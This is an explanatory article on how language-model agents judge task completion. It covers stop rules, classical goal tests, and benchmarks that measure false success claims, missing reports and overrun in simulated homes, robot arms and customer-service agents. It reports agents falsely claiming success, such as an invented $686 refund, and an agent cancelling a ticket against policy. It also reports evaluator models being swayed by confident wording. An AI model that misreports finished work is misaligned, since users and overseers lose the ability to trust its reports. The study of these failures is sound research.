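# How language-model agents decide that a task or subtask is finished

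## How an agent's run ends, and the ways it can end wrongly

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by calling a large language model repeatedly. Unlike a chatbot that only replies with text, an agent can also open files, run commands, fill in web forms or move a robot arm, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The number of actions isn't fixed in advance, so something has to determine when the agent has done enough. Often the run ends when the model stops taking actions and writes a closing message. In other designs, a test, a second model or a limit on time or money ends the run.

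### The loop

The model in an agent only takes in text and produces text, so an ordinary program, the harness, acts for it. The harness offers the model a list of tools, such as running a shell command or searching the web, and carries out the ones the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each such round is a step. The steps continue until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Everything from the user's request to that message is one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool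 calls. A run can contain several turns, and its full record (the model's messages, its actions and what the environment returned) is called its trajectory.

In the loop that Bolin describes, the agent's closing message "signals a termination state" and control returns to the user. A message counts as closing if it contains no tool call, whatever its wording, so it may report finished work or ask a follow-up question. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram, the agent reports that it has added one, and the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed. The turn had ended correctly by the harness's rule, but the user did not think the job was finished.

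A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. After hours of work, a model may therefore be judging its progress from a condensed version of what it did.

### One small task and four ways to stop

Suppose a bookkeeping program has an invoice page with a date filter. A user filters for invoices from 1 to 31 March, and the ones from 31 March are missing. She tells a coding agent, "The date filter is broken, please fix it." The invoices are missing because the program treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day and keeps only invoices with an earlier time stamp.

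The agent finds the comparison and changes "earlier than" to "earlier than or equal to". The change looks right but adds only invoices stamped at exactly midnight. A proper fix would compare against the start of 1 April.

The completion criterion is the condition that must hold for the task to count as done, such as the page showing every invoice dated 1 to 31 March and no others. The completion claim is the agent's statement that the task is done, such as "I have fixed the invoice filter." The stop rule is whatever ends the run, and there are four main kinds.

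A run can be set to stop when the agent says it has finished. The agent might then write "I fixed the date filter" and end the run with the bug still there, which the user would discover only at the end of April. This rule is attractive because it needs only the model, so it can be used for any task.

An environment check tests the state of the program rather than relying on what the agent says. The harness creates an invoice stamped 31 March at 14:00, applies the filter and looks for the invoice in the result. With the agent's first repair, the invoice is missing, so the harness returns the failure to the model, and the agent keeps working until a repair passes. But the check covers only the cases its author included, and the bad repair would have passed if the author had stamped the trial invoice at midnight.

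An evaluator is a second model that reads the request, the changed code and perhaps the trajectory, then judges whether the criterion holds. It doesn't need a test written in advance, and it can judge qualities that are hard to test, such as whether an error message is clear. It may catch the midnight slip, or it may accept the new comparison, as the first model did. If it sees only the agent's closing message, it adds very little evidence beyond the agent's own claim.

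A budget ends the run after, say, thirty steps or two dollars, whatever state the work is in. The agent may have fixed the bug by then, or it may be halfway through an edit, leaving the program unable to start.

Designers can combine these. A claim can trigger a check, a failed check can send the agent back to work, and a budget can limit how long this repeats. The run then ends when a check passes or the budget runs out, whichever comes first.

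Subtasks also have completion criteria and completion claims. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool for updating a task plan. If the model marks "find the faulty comparison" as done, it is claiming to have completed that subtask. The turn continues whether or not the claim is true, so a false claim does no immediate harm, but later steps rely on the subtask having been completed.

### The possible outcomes

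When a run ends, the criterion either holds or does not, and the agent has claimed success, claimed failure or claimed nothing.

| | Agent claims the task is done | Agent claims it failed | Agent makes no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion holds** | Correct finish | Wrong report of failure | Fine if a check ended the run; overrun if the agent kept working until the budget ran out |
| **Criterion does not hold** | False success; also a premature stop if more work would have helped | Correct report if the task was hopeless; premature stop if it was not | Premature stop if the agent was still making progress; overrun if it had long since ceased to |

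In a false success, the agent claims completion but the criterion does not hold, as in the midnight comparison. This is probably the most harmful outcome, because the claim gives the user a reason to stop checking. A wrong report of failure mostly leads someone to redo finished work.

A premature stop ends a run while the task is unfinished and the agent could still have made progress, whether or not the agent claims to have finished. An agent that reads two files, gives up and says so has stopped prematurely, and so has one that a tight budget cuts off a step before the repair. Runs that end with a question are harder to classify. Stopping is right if the agent needs the answer, such as whether a filter should use the invoice date or the payment date, but premature if the agent is only asking whether to do what the user has just requested.

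Overrun means continuing after the task is done, or after further work has stopped being worthwhile. The table captures overrun poorly because it records only how things stood at the end. An agent might repair the filter at step 8, spend twenty more steps tidying neighbouring code, and then truthfully claim success. That run belongs in the "correct finish" cell, and only the trajectory shows the wasted steps. The tidying can also break the filter again, which moves the run down a row.

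The table also treats completion as yes or no. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith object in *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents* that this can be a poor approximation of real situations, where agents achieve goals over time and a goal is satisfied to some degree at any given point. For example, the invoice page might work while the printed report, which uses its own copy of the same code, still loses the last day. The table can keep its two rows, but someone must first decide how much of a goal has to be satisfied for the task to count as complete.

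### Goal tests before language models

Researchers in artificial intelligence were writing down completion criteria half a century before anyone had a language model to test against them. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented a planner for a robot that moves boxes about. STRIPS holds a world model, which is a set of logical formulas such as AT(B, b), "box B is at location b". The goal is a formula in the same language. "Get boxes B and C to location a" becomes

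AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a)

and the problem is solved when STRIPS produces a world model that satisfies this formula. Each available action, or operator, has a precondition, a list of formulas to delete from the model and a list to add. Pushing a box from m to n requires the robot and the box to be at m; it deletes those two facts and adds that both are now at n. Before trying anything, STRIPS uses a theorem prover to see whether the goal already follows from the initial model, in which case there is nothing to do. Otherwise it takes the unfinished proof as the "difference" between the present state and the goal, and looks for operators that would let the proof continue. If the robot starts at a, with the boxes at b and c, a four-operator plan will do: go to b, push B to a, go to c, push C to a.

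This stop rule is very clean, but it has two limits. First, the test runs on the planner's model while the robot stands still. Fikes and Nilsson warn readers not to confuse an operator, which changes the model, with the routine that moves the robot, and they refer to other papers for the monitoring of execution. If a box slips off course during the push, the goal formula is still provable in the model. Second, in *STRIPS*, the technical note that preceded the journal paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) have the prover give up after a preset amount of effort and treat the goal as not yet shown, so a missing proof does not establish that the goal is unmet.

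Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, handles termination differently. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an "option" as a course of action that may last many time steps. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may begin, a policy that picks the actions, and a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s. An option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and a termination condition that ends the option once the door is open.

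In this scheme, an option can end without succeeding. In one example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot docks with its battery charger, and β equals 1 when the robot has docked but also when the charger is out of sight, because the policy is of no use there. They also want options that can time out, and they show that the simplest kind cannot, because its β depends only on the current state, which does not record how long the option has been running. A timeout needs a β that can depend on everything since the option began. The stop rules for the date filter differ in the same way, since whether the filter works depends only on the current program, while whether thirty steps have gone by depends on the trajectory.

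Neither scheme deals much with agents that are wrong about the world. Philosophers and logicians working on intention studied this problem. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives a slightly altered version of the central definition, the persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes that p is false, wants p to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. A further clause names the agent's reason for having the goal, and the agent may also drop the goal once it believes that the reason no longer holds.

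This definition depends on what the agent believes. The theory explicitly allows for incomplete and incorrect beliefs, so an agent that sincerely mistakes the midnight comparison for a repair is entitled to drop the goal. An agent can therefore be rationally committed to a goal and still wrongly conclude that it has succeeded. The second exit, believing that the goal is impossible, matters as much as the first, because an agent that can stop only on success will continue an impossible task until its budget runs out.

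Levesque and colleagues also consider goals that two agents share. If one agent privately discovers that the goal has been achieved, or cannot be, it takes on a new commitment to make this known to the other. They compare this to a contract, where a party must be prepared to show that it has met the terms. An agent that tells the user "I fixed the date filter" reports success without showing evidence of it.

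In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues found that most practical agent systems had left out the goal test. For speed, those systems treated a goal as a set of procedures to run, with no description of the state the procedures were meant to achieve, so they could not check whether they had achieved it. In the paper's example, a hungry cat plans to jump to a chair and then to a table with food on it. If somebody moves the food, the cat can complete the plan and still have nothing to eat. If the cat finds food on a shelf along the way, it should abandon the plan and eat. The paper proposes the construct Goal(s, P, f), in which the agent pursues condition s using the plans P and fails if f becomes true. Execution stops if and only if s or f holds, so if a plan finishes and neither holds, the agent tries again. The agent still evaluates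 both conditions against its own beliefs.

### Leaving it to the model

Most early language-model agents had no separate test of whether a task was finished. ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. When answering questions from Wikipedia, the model could only search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. The model chose when to use "finish", which ended the episode. A benchmark could check the answer against a known solution afterwards, but the agent had no access to that solution while it worked.

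AutoGPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, applied the idea to open-ended projects. The user typed in a few goals, and the program repeatedly called the model to choose the next command. One of the available commands declared the task complete. Users soon reported that the program ran too long rather than stopping too early, repeating searches and redrafting plans until they interrupted it or got tired of paying for the calls.

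It is hard to find a goal test for these agents like the one in STRIPS. Whoever gave STRIPS a task wrote the goal in the vocabulary of the world model, so it was clear what it meant for a model to satisfy the goal. A request like "The date filter is broken, please fix it" isn't written in such a vocabulary. It leaves open whether the range includes the end date, which time zone a day belongs to, what an empty end date should do, and whether the printed report is part of the job. The user may not have thought about any of these questions, and she may discover her views on them only when she sees the result.

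The user also expects things she would never think to mention, such as the other pages still working afterwards. In STRIPS, whatever an operator does not delete from the model carries over unchanged. Changing one line of a real program can affect other parts of it, so a test of the stated goal can pass even though the agent has broken something else. STRIPS also describes the world as a list of formulas that a prover can consult, whereas an agent has to inspect a program's behaviour through tool calls, which cost money and show only part of it. Somebody still has to turn the request into a condition that a machine can check, and when the user has not done so, the model that is about to do the work usually has to.

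## Household agents in simulation: finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

A simulated house avoids one difficulty of the date filter example. Whoever writes the task "turn on the lamp" can also define completion in the simulator's own terms, much as STRIPS users wrote goals as formulas, and a program can then check whether the lamp is on. If the agent cannot see the result of that check, it has to judge for itself whether it has finished, and researchers can compare its judgement with the result.

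In some early navigation experiments, the simulator ended the run and counted a success as soon as the robot came close enough to its goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) advised against this because it also rewards an agent that reaches the goal by chance without recognising it. The paper recommended that the agent issue a DONE action and that researchers score its position at that moment, even if it was closer to the goal earlier. This makes recognising the goal part of the task. However, the result is still a single pass or fail, so a robot that never finds the kitchen scores the same as one that enters it but leaves before issuing DONE.

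### Two scores for one lamp

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits that single score in two. In one example, an agent switches on a lamp as asked, then keeps walking around because it has not recognised that the task is over. The paper's benchmark, VIGIL, gives such an agent credit for switching on the lamp but not for ending the task.

VIGIL has 1,000 episodes, each a single attempt at one task in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. They fall into eight families of 125. Four families test one ability each and allow 5 to 20 steps. The abilities are clicking on a named object, walking up to a visible one, finding one that is out of view, and stating whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. The other four families combine abilities and allow 25 to 40 steps. In these, the agent might have to walk to a fridge and open it, search for an object before operating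 it, take something out of a container and put it elsewhere, or clear an obstacle first.

At each step the agent receives one first-person colour image and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It gets no map, no position and no message about whether its last action worked. If it clicks on a lamp, only the next image can show whether the lamp came on. To end the episode, the agent must submit a report with a status, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", and a short justification. Otherwise the episode runs until it reaches the step limit or the agent has issued too many malformed actions. A program then compares the report with the simulator's hidden state, but this check affects only the score, not when the episode ends.

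Chen and colleagues compute two values for each episode:

W = 1 if the final state of the world meets the goal, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1, the agent's last action is a report, and the report matches the state; 0 otherwise

For the lamp, this gives:

| How the episode ends | W | B | W − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, agent reports success | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp on, agent walks about until its steps run out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
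| Lamp off, agent reports success | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp off, agent reports failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp off, no report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all episodes, W minus B is the share in which the agent reached the goal but didn't report it correctly. As the table shows, a small gap doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because false claims of success don't add to it. An agent that announced success at the end of every episode would have no gap on tasks with a goal to achieve, even if it rarely achieved the goal. The gap also cannot exceed W, so an agent that almost never reaches the goal will have a small gap whatever it reports.

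### Models that report falsely and models that never report

Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from ByteDance, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, reach the goal almost equally often (W is 40.4% and 39.9%), but their B scores are 37.1% and 17.4%. Much of the difference comes from very easy episodes. When the task is just to click on a named object and report, InternVL clicks on the right object 79.2% of the time but earns B only 16.0% of the time. Doubao's rates are 76.8% and 75.2%.

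The counts below are out of 1,000 episodes per model.

| Model | W | B | Goal met, no report | False claims of success | Share of those at zero progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 | 225 | 80% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 | 353 | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 | 49 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4 | 302 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 | 650 | 88% |

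InternVL met the goal in 399 episodes but filed no report in 201 of them. Most of its actions after meeting the goal were further movements around the house, a clear case of overrun. Across all episodes, including those with unfinished tasks, 66.1% ended without a report.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, errs the other way. It filed false reports in 69.9% of episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. These rates are higher than the table's counts of false success because they also include wrong answers about whether something is on or open. Claude's gap between W and B is only 4.1 points, close to Gemini's 1.3, yet Chen and colleagues found that it filed a report in 91.7% of the episodes where the goal was unmet. Gemini's small gap better reflects real success, since it reached the goal more than twice as often as Claude, but it also falsely claimed success 225 times, which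 is a lot for the best model in the comparison.

The scoring program tracks progress from 0 to 1, using measures such as the distance to the target, the state of the object and whether a click landed on the right thing. Across the ten models in the main comparison, between 65% and 88% of false success claims came at exactly zero, so most were not near misses. An agent at zero may still have acted, since one that walks the wrong way or clicks on the wrong object also stays at zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misread the scene, or that it may report success to end the task when it has no better action to take. The agent's recorded behaviour isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

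Correct reports came on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the goal was first met. This suggests that agents tend to end the episode almost immediately after meeting the goal or not at all.

A low B can reflect trouble with the reporting format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tuned for robotics, had the relevant object in view in 94.4% of the on/off and open/closed episodes but scored zero on B, because it answered "success" or "fail" where the scoring program accepts only a state such as "on". Prompt wording seems to matter less. The standard prompt warns models against reporting success just because the scene looks plausible. When Chen and colleagues deleted that warning for 20 open-weight configurations, B moved by at most 4.8 points. They did not run this test on the closed models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4.

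### Better movement and different reports

Agents might end tasks badly simply because they move badly. An agent that uses all its steps walking into a table, for example, has none left for a report. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran ten models with two extra signals after each action, indicating whether the object was too far away to operate and whether something had blocked the path. Real robots can often sense both conditions, and neither signal indicates whether the task is complete.

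Four models improved greatly on both W and B. Gemini gained 13.9 and 13.0 points, and Doubao gained 12.1 and 12.6. These models had mainly struggled to reach the goal, and once they reached it more often, they usually reported it. Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8, and its false reports fell by 23 points, but its episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points and its B score rose by only 0.9. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in about half of its episodes.

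This rules out blocked paths and out-of-reach objects as the whole explanation for bad endings. The evidence is weaker for InternVL. Its W did not rise, and it still hit an obstacle about seven times per episode, so the extra signals did little to improve its movement. The 201 episodes in which InternVL finished the task but failed to report it are stronger evidence.

Chen and colleagues also kept the original runs and changed only the final report. If every episode ends with "success", InternVL's B rises from 17.4% to 29.1%, and that of Qwen3-VL-32B, another open-weight model, rises from 18.9% to 28.9%. Both had originally scored slightly below what random reports would have earned. Poor execution can't explain the lost points, because the goal already held at the end of the episodes where they were lost. The result doesn't show that the models could have picked the right moment to stop,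 because the substituted report comes only after the steps have run out.

For the other eight models, always reporting success lowers B, in Gemini's case from 56.4% to 45.8%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems that their own reports track the truth, because B neither penalizes a false claim of success nor rewards an honest admission of failure. On any task with a goal to achieve, always claiming success therefore cannot score lower than the model's own reports. The entire drop comes from the on/off and open/closed questions, where "success" is never an accepted answer. The exercise does rule out forgetting to report as the main reason GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored badly.

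### Walking past the goal

VIGIL cannot show why an agent fails to stop, but a navigation experiment found that one model failed because it did not recognise that it had reached its target. *StopWatch* (2026) describes this model, which was trained to find objects by imitating an expert. When searching for kinds of object not included in its training, it came within 0.25 metres of the target in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, often walking past without stopping. The expert's demonstrations contain many examples of searching, which looks much the same for any object, but each contains only one STOP from which to learn what arrival looks like. When the researchers told the same model before each action whether the target was in view and how far away it was, success rose to 89%, and failures after reaching the target fell from 24% to 5%.

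Recent general-purpose models show the same gap between reaching a goal and recognising it, but its size depends heavily on the surrounding program. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on following route instructions through simulated buildings. Of 50 episodes, 26 ended within 3 metres of the destination, the usual test of success. The system stopped by itself in 18 of those, and in the other eight it was within range when its 100 steps ran out. One episode ended 0.68 metres from the destination while the system was still trying to move forward. These figures describe the whole system, not the model alone, because the surrounding code chose what the model saw and had to approve every STOP.

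With other harnesses, the same model stops much more readily. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), it issued STOP in 96 to 99 episodes per run, and it had passed through the goal area earlier in only one to three of each run's failed episodes. In one of these episodes, it stopped 12.3 metres from the goal, next to a fire extinguisher and a doorway that seemed to fit the instructions. It succeeded at the same task in the other two runs.

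In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models only a camera and four actions: forward, left, right and STOP. Astra averaged 75.7% success on the 100-episode set from which Dai and colleagues took their 50. For some other models, the paper also lists how often the agent came near the goal at any point, so the gap between that rate and the success rate shows how often an agent came near the goal but still failed. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 came near in 58.3% of episodes and succeeded in 49.0%, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 came near in 84.7% and succeeded in 82.3%. Opus 5.5 therefore rarely failed after coming near the goal, but it still sometimes stopped in the wrong place. A model-assisted review, which no human checked independently, attributed 15 of its 44 failures on route instructions to a wrong stopping location.

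### Robot arms controlled by code

Completion is harder to judge when the task is to handle an object than when it is to reach a place, because a mug can look as if it is on its hook when it isn't. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment with a simulated two-armed robot and 25 tasks, such as hanging up a mug, stacking three bowls and opening a microwave. The agent controls the robot through tool calls or by writing Python programs. It sees camera images and, unlike in VIGIL, also receives measurements, such as where the arm ended up and whether the fingers touched something. To finish, it calls a function named "done" with a written report and a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden check decides whether the task succeeded, and the agent never sees the result.

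An agent cannot tell from feedback about the arm alone whether the task is done, because the arm can reach exactly the commanded position with nothing in its grip. In 122 of 491 failed attempts, the robot reached the right place with the object under control but either did not achieve the required result or achieved it and then lost it. Success in 21 of the 25 tasks depends only on the end state, so an agent that stacks the bowls and then knocks them over has failed.

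Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at every task, or 75 attempts per combination. The three most successful combinations were GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex CLI, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 in a harness written for the benchmark. An overclaim is a claim of success on a failed attempt, and an underclaim is a claim of failure on a successful one.

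| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, benchmark harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Claimed failure (underclaim) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Failed attempts** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| Claimed failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed success (overclaim) | 3 | 13 | 11 |
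| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

The rate of overclaiming depends on the denominator. Astra's three overclaims are 4% of its 75 attempts and 15% of its 20 failures. For someone who has just received a claim of success, the relevant rate is the share of such claims that are false. That is 3 of 57 for Astra, or about 5%, and about 27% for Opus in both the benchmark harness (13 of 49) and Claude Code (11 of 41). Astra's rate is lower partly because it failed less often, but it also reported failure more often when it did fail, in 14 of 20 failed attempts, compared with 14 of 38 for Opus in the benchmark harness and 12 of 41 in Claude Code. Since Astra ran in only one harness, the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the model.

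Errors ran almost entirely in one direction. Across all nine combinations there were 74 overclaims and two underclaims. When an agent had failed and did make a claim, the claim was false slightly more often than not, 74 times out of 146. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 37 explicit claims, and 19 of them were false claims of success. (Agents that only handle text, such as those in customer service, also report success falsely.)

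Most failed attempts in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, 345 of 491, ended with no claim, compared with only nine of the 184 successful ones. This differs from InternVL's silent episodes, in which the agent had often finished the task. Most of the 345 came from agents that hit a limit before finishing, and what they would have claimed is unknown. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, 69 of which hit a limit. Whether an agent gets as far as a claim also depends on how it uses its budget. A whole Python program counts as one tool call, and the four combinations that relied most on programs hit the tool-call limit in 6.3% of attempts, against 56.5% for the other five.

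### From simulated rooms to real ones

None of these percentages should be expected to hold in a real home. Chen and colleagues have not established whether their results extend to more realistic simulators or to physical robots. They also note that requiring a report may itself reveal errors that a plain stop action would leave hidden. Lyu and colleagues used one fixed arrangement of objects for each task and did not test transfer to real robots.

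The most direct evidence on transfer to a physical robot comes from 31 trials in which Zhou and colleagues ran their agent, which uses a camera and four actions, on a four-legged robot. The agent completed some return routes and identified a person by their white shoes, but it only pretended to pick things up. The robot reported the movement it had been told to make even when it hadn't completed it, so after an incomplete turn the agent could carry on in the wrong direction with a record of a correct turn. The agent also turned too early in a doorway and wedged the robot's rear, which was out of the camera's view. Zhou and colleagues list stopping among the remaining difficulties. They designed the trials by hand and give no success rate, so the trials don't establish how often these problems occur.

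Simulations could understate or overstate how well agents would do on real robots. VIGIL's standard setting withholds signals that many real robots have, and several models did much better once they received them. But simulations also leave out physical problems such as a lamp's loose plug or a robot slipping on a rug. The separation between carrying out a task and judging whether it is finished probably carries over to real robots, since it appears in walking, clicking and grasping, and in models of very different strength. It is harder to measure in a real kitchen, because W and B both depend on a hidden state that a program can look up only in simulation. A person or a trained success detector has to judge from what is visible instead, and can make the same mistakes as the agent.

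## Customer-service and app agents that report success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example of false success in which an airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, but the airline's database has no record of either. Unlike someone who can see whether a robot has switched on a lamp, this customer has only the agent's message to go on, and she may not find out until her card statement arrives.

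For this workshop paper, Advani reanalysed only runs that others had published from two benchmarks, to see how often failed agents claimed success and whether a program could catch those false claims.

### Two benchmarks and two ways of labelling

The first benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and uses tools to read and change the company's records. The simulated customer can end the conversation, so an agent that sounds finished can cause its own run to end. Afterwards a program compares the final state with the correct one and scores the run 1 or 0.

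Advani collected 9,876 of these runs from eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed in 1,730 of them. A program sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set signals completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and the second signals failure or a handoff, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its message matches only the first set, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

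*Position* (2026) describes the second benchmark, AppWorld, as a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, filled with the messages and purchases of about 100 fictitious people. The agent writes code that sends requests (API calls) to these apps. When it finishes, it can record a status of "success" or "fail", so finding claims of success requires no phrase search. Separate tests check what has changed in the apps. A false success is a run with the status "success" that fails these tests.

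The AppWorld runs are old, from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and they cover four agent designs. Two of the designs never wrote any status except "success", so their status did not show whether the agent judged the run successful. Advani therefore dropped those two designs, along with every run without a status, which left 1,879 failed runs.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
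|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | none |

These figures are shares of failed runs. In the airline and retail settings, about one in nine success claims was false, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim. If some did not, the share was somewhat higher. In AppWorld, agents using the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false.

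AppWorld's 75.8% depends a good deal on which runs Advani left out. The two designs Advani kept also produced 1,042 runs with no status, which the percentage excludes. If all of those failed, as seems likely for agents that stopped partway, false successes make up about 49% of failures, close to the airline and retail figures. Leaving out the other two designs lowered the percentage, because every status in their failed runs was false.

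In tau2-bench, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before it answers. Advani found that when the Qwen model falsely reported success, its reasoning tended to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. On the easiest tasks in AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 API calls on average, against 37 for those that admitted failure, so they seem to have stopped too soon. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had explored for longer than those that admitted failure, making 51 calls against 34.

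### A customer who can check

Telecom's 3% stands out. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong (2025) designed this setting to be "dual-control", meaning that both the customer and the agent have tools. If the agent says it has fixed the phone, the customer can test it and reply that it still has no signal, and the conversation continues. In the airline and retail settings, only the agent can use tools, so the customer cannot independently check a refund.

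Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only dual-control setting, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the other settings in more than who holds the tools. Telecom agents troubleshoot devices, whereas the phrase lists lean towards refunds, bookings and orders, so a claim like "Your mobile data is working again" matches neither list. Wording probably doesn't fully explain telecom's low share of false successes, because the share would reach only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success. Handoffs are harder to rule out. Transferring the customer to a human counts as an honest failure, so agents that transfer readily will have few false successes whether or not the customer can check anything. A better test would run the same tasks with and without the customer's tools.

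### Detecting false claims

A company that runs such an agent can't compare each conversation with a correct final state, because nobody has written one down. A common substitute is an evaluator that reads the transcript. Advani tested five evaluators on 295 tau2-bench runs and scored them by area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases. Suppose the detector gives each run a suspicion score s. Pick one false success and one real success at random. Then

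AUROC = P(s_false > s_real) + ½ P(s_false = s_real)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score real successes higher than false ones. For example, if two false successes have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three real ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

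No evaluator scored above 0.65. Advani also trained simple classifiers on the frequency of words and two-word phrases in the closing messages, and these did much better.

| Detector on tau2-bench | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full transcript | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, closing message removed | 0.640 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full transcript and correct task specification | 0.632 |
| Word-count classifiers, new tasks | 0.825 and 0.849 |
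| Word-count classifiers, trained on airline and tested on retail or the reverse | 0.665 and 0.696 |

Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the five models. The other four (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) are older, so the result may not hold for current models.

Advani's explanation is that confident language misleads the evaluators. The evaluators rated runs with completion phrases as more complete than runs with failure phrases, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that writes "I cannot process this" gives the evaluator good evidence of failure. Honest failures should therefore be easier to spot than false successes.

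Two more direct tests in the paper only partly support this explanation. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640 and o3-mini's from 0.478 to 0.554, but barely changed Llama's and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. It should have helped much more if the message were the main problem. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to claim success confidently, without changing the tool calls. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Confident wording can therefore sway an evaluator, but in most cases it didn't, so something else must account for many of the errors.

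Advani's conclusion that the evaluators had the facts and failed to use them is also uncertain. The paper compares Sonnet's score of 0.632 with the task specification to its score of 0.640 without the closing message. But the specification was added to the full transcript, on which Sonnet had scored 0.576, so the extra information may have helped a little.

### How far to trust the classifiers

The tau2-bench result is partly circular, because a phrase search decided which failures counted as false successes and the classifier then learned from the phrases in the same messages. Advani checked for this by hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases, which lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and by training on everything except the closing message, which still gave 0.924. These results are reassuring, but they seem to come from tests on tasks that also appeared in training, where a classifier can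 do well by learning which tasks usually fail. On new tasks, one classifier's score falls from 0.940 to 0.825 even with the closing message available.

The labels are rough. If a run failed and the agent had said "Your flight has been delayed, so the fare is not refundable", the program would label the run a false success because the sentence contains "has been". Such cases seem uncommon. Human review of 200 failed runs matched the program's label on 91.5% of them, although the sample left out the ambiguous runs.

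The phrase search also doesn't check what the agent did. Suppose the airline's policy forbids cancelling a certain ticket, but the agent cancels it anyway and reports the cancellation. This counts as a false success because the run fails and the message claims completion, even though the reservation was cancelled. Comparing the message with the database would expose the invented $686 refund but miss this error. Advani doesn't report how many false successes are of each kind.

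On AppWorld, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.54 for the best evaluator and 0.95 for a classifier that reads the sequence of API calls. The evaluators were tested on 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, with no real successes. A perfect evaluator asked whether the agent had completed its task would answer "no" all 200 times and score 0.5, so the 0.54 can't show that evaluators are bad at judging task completion.

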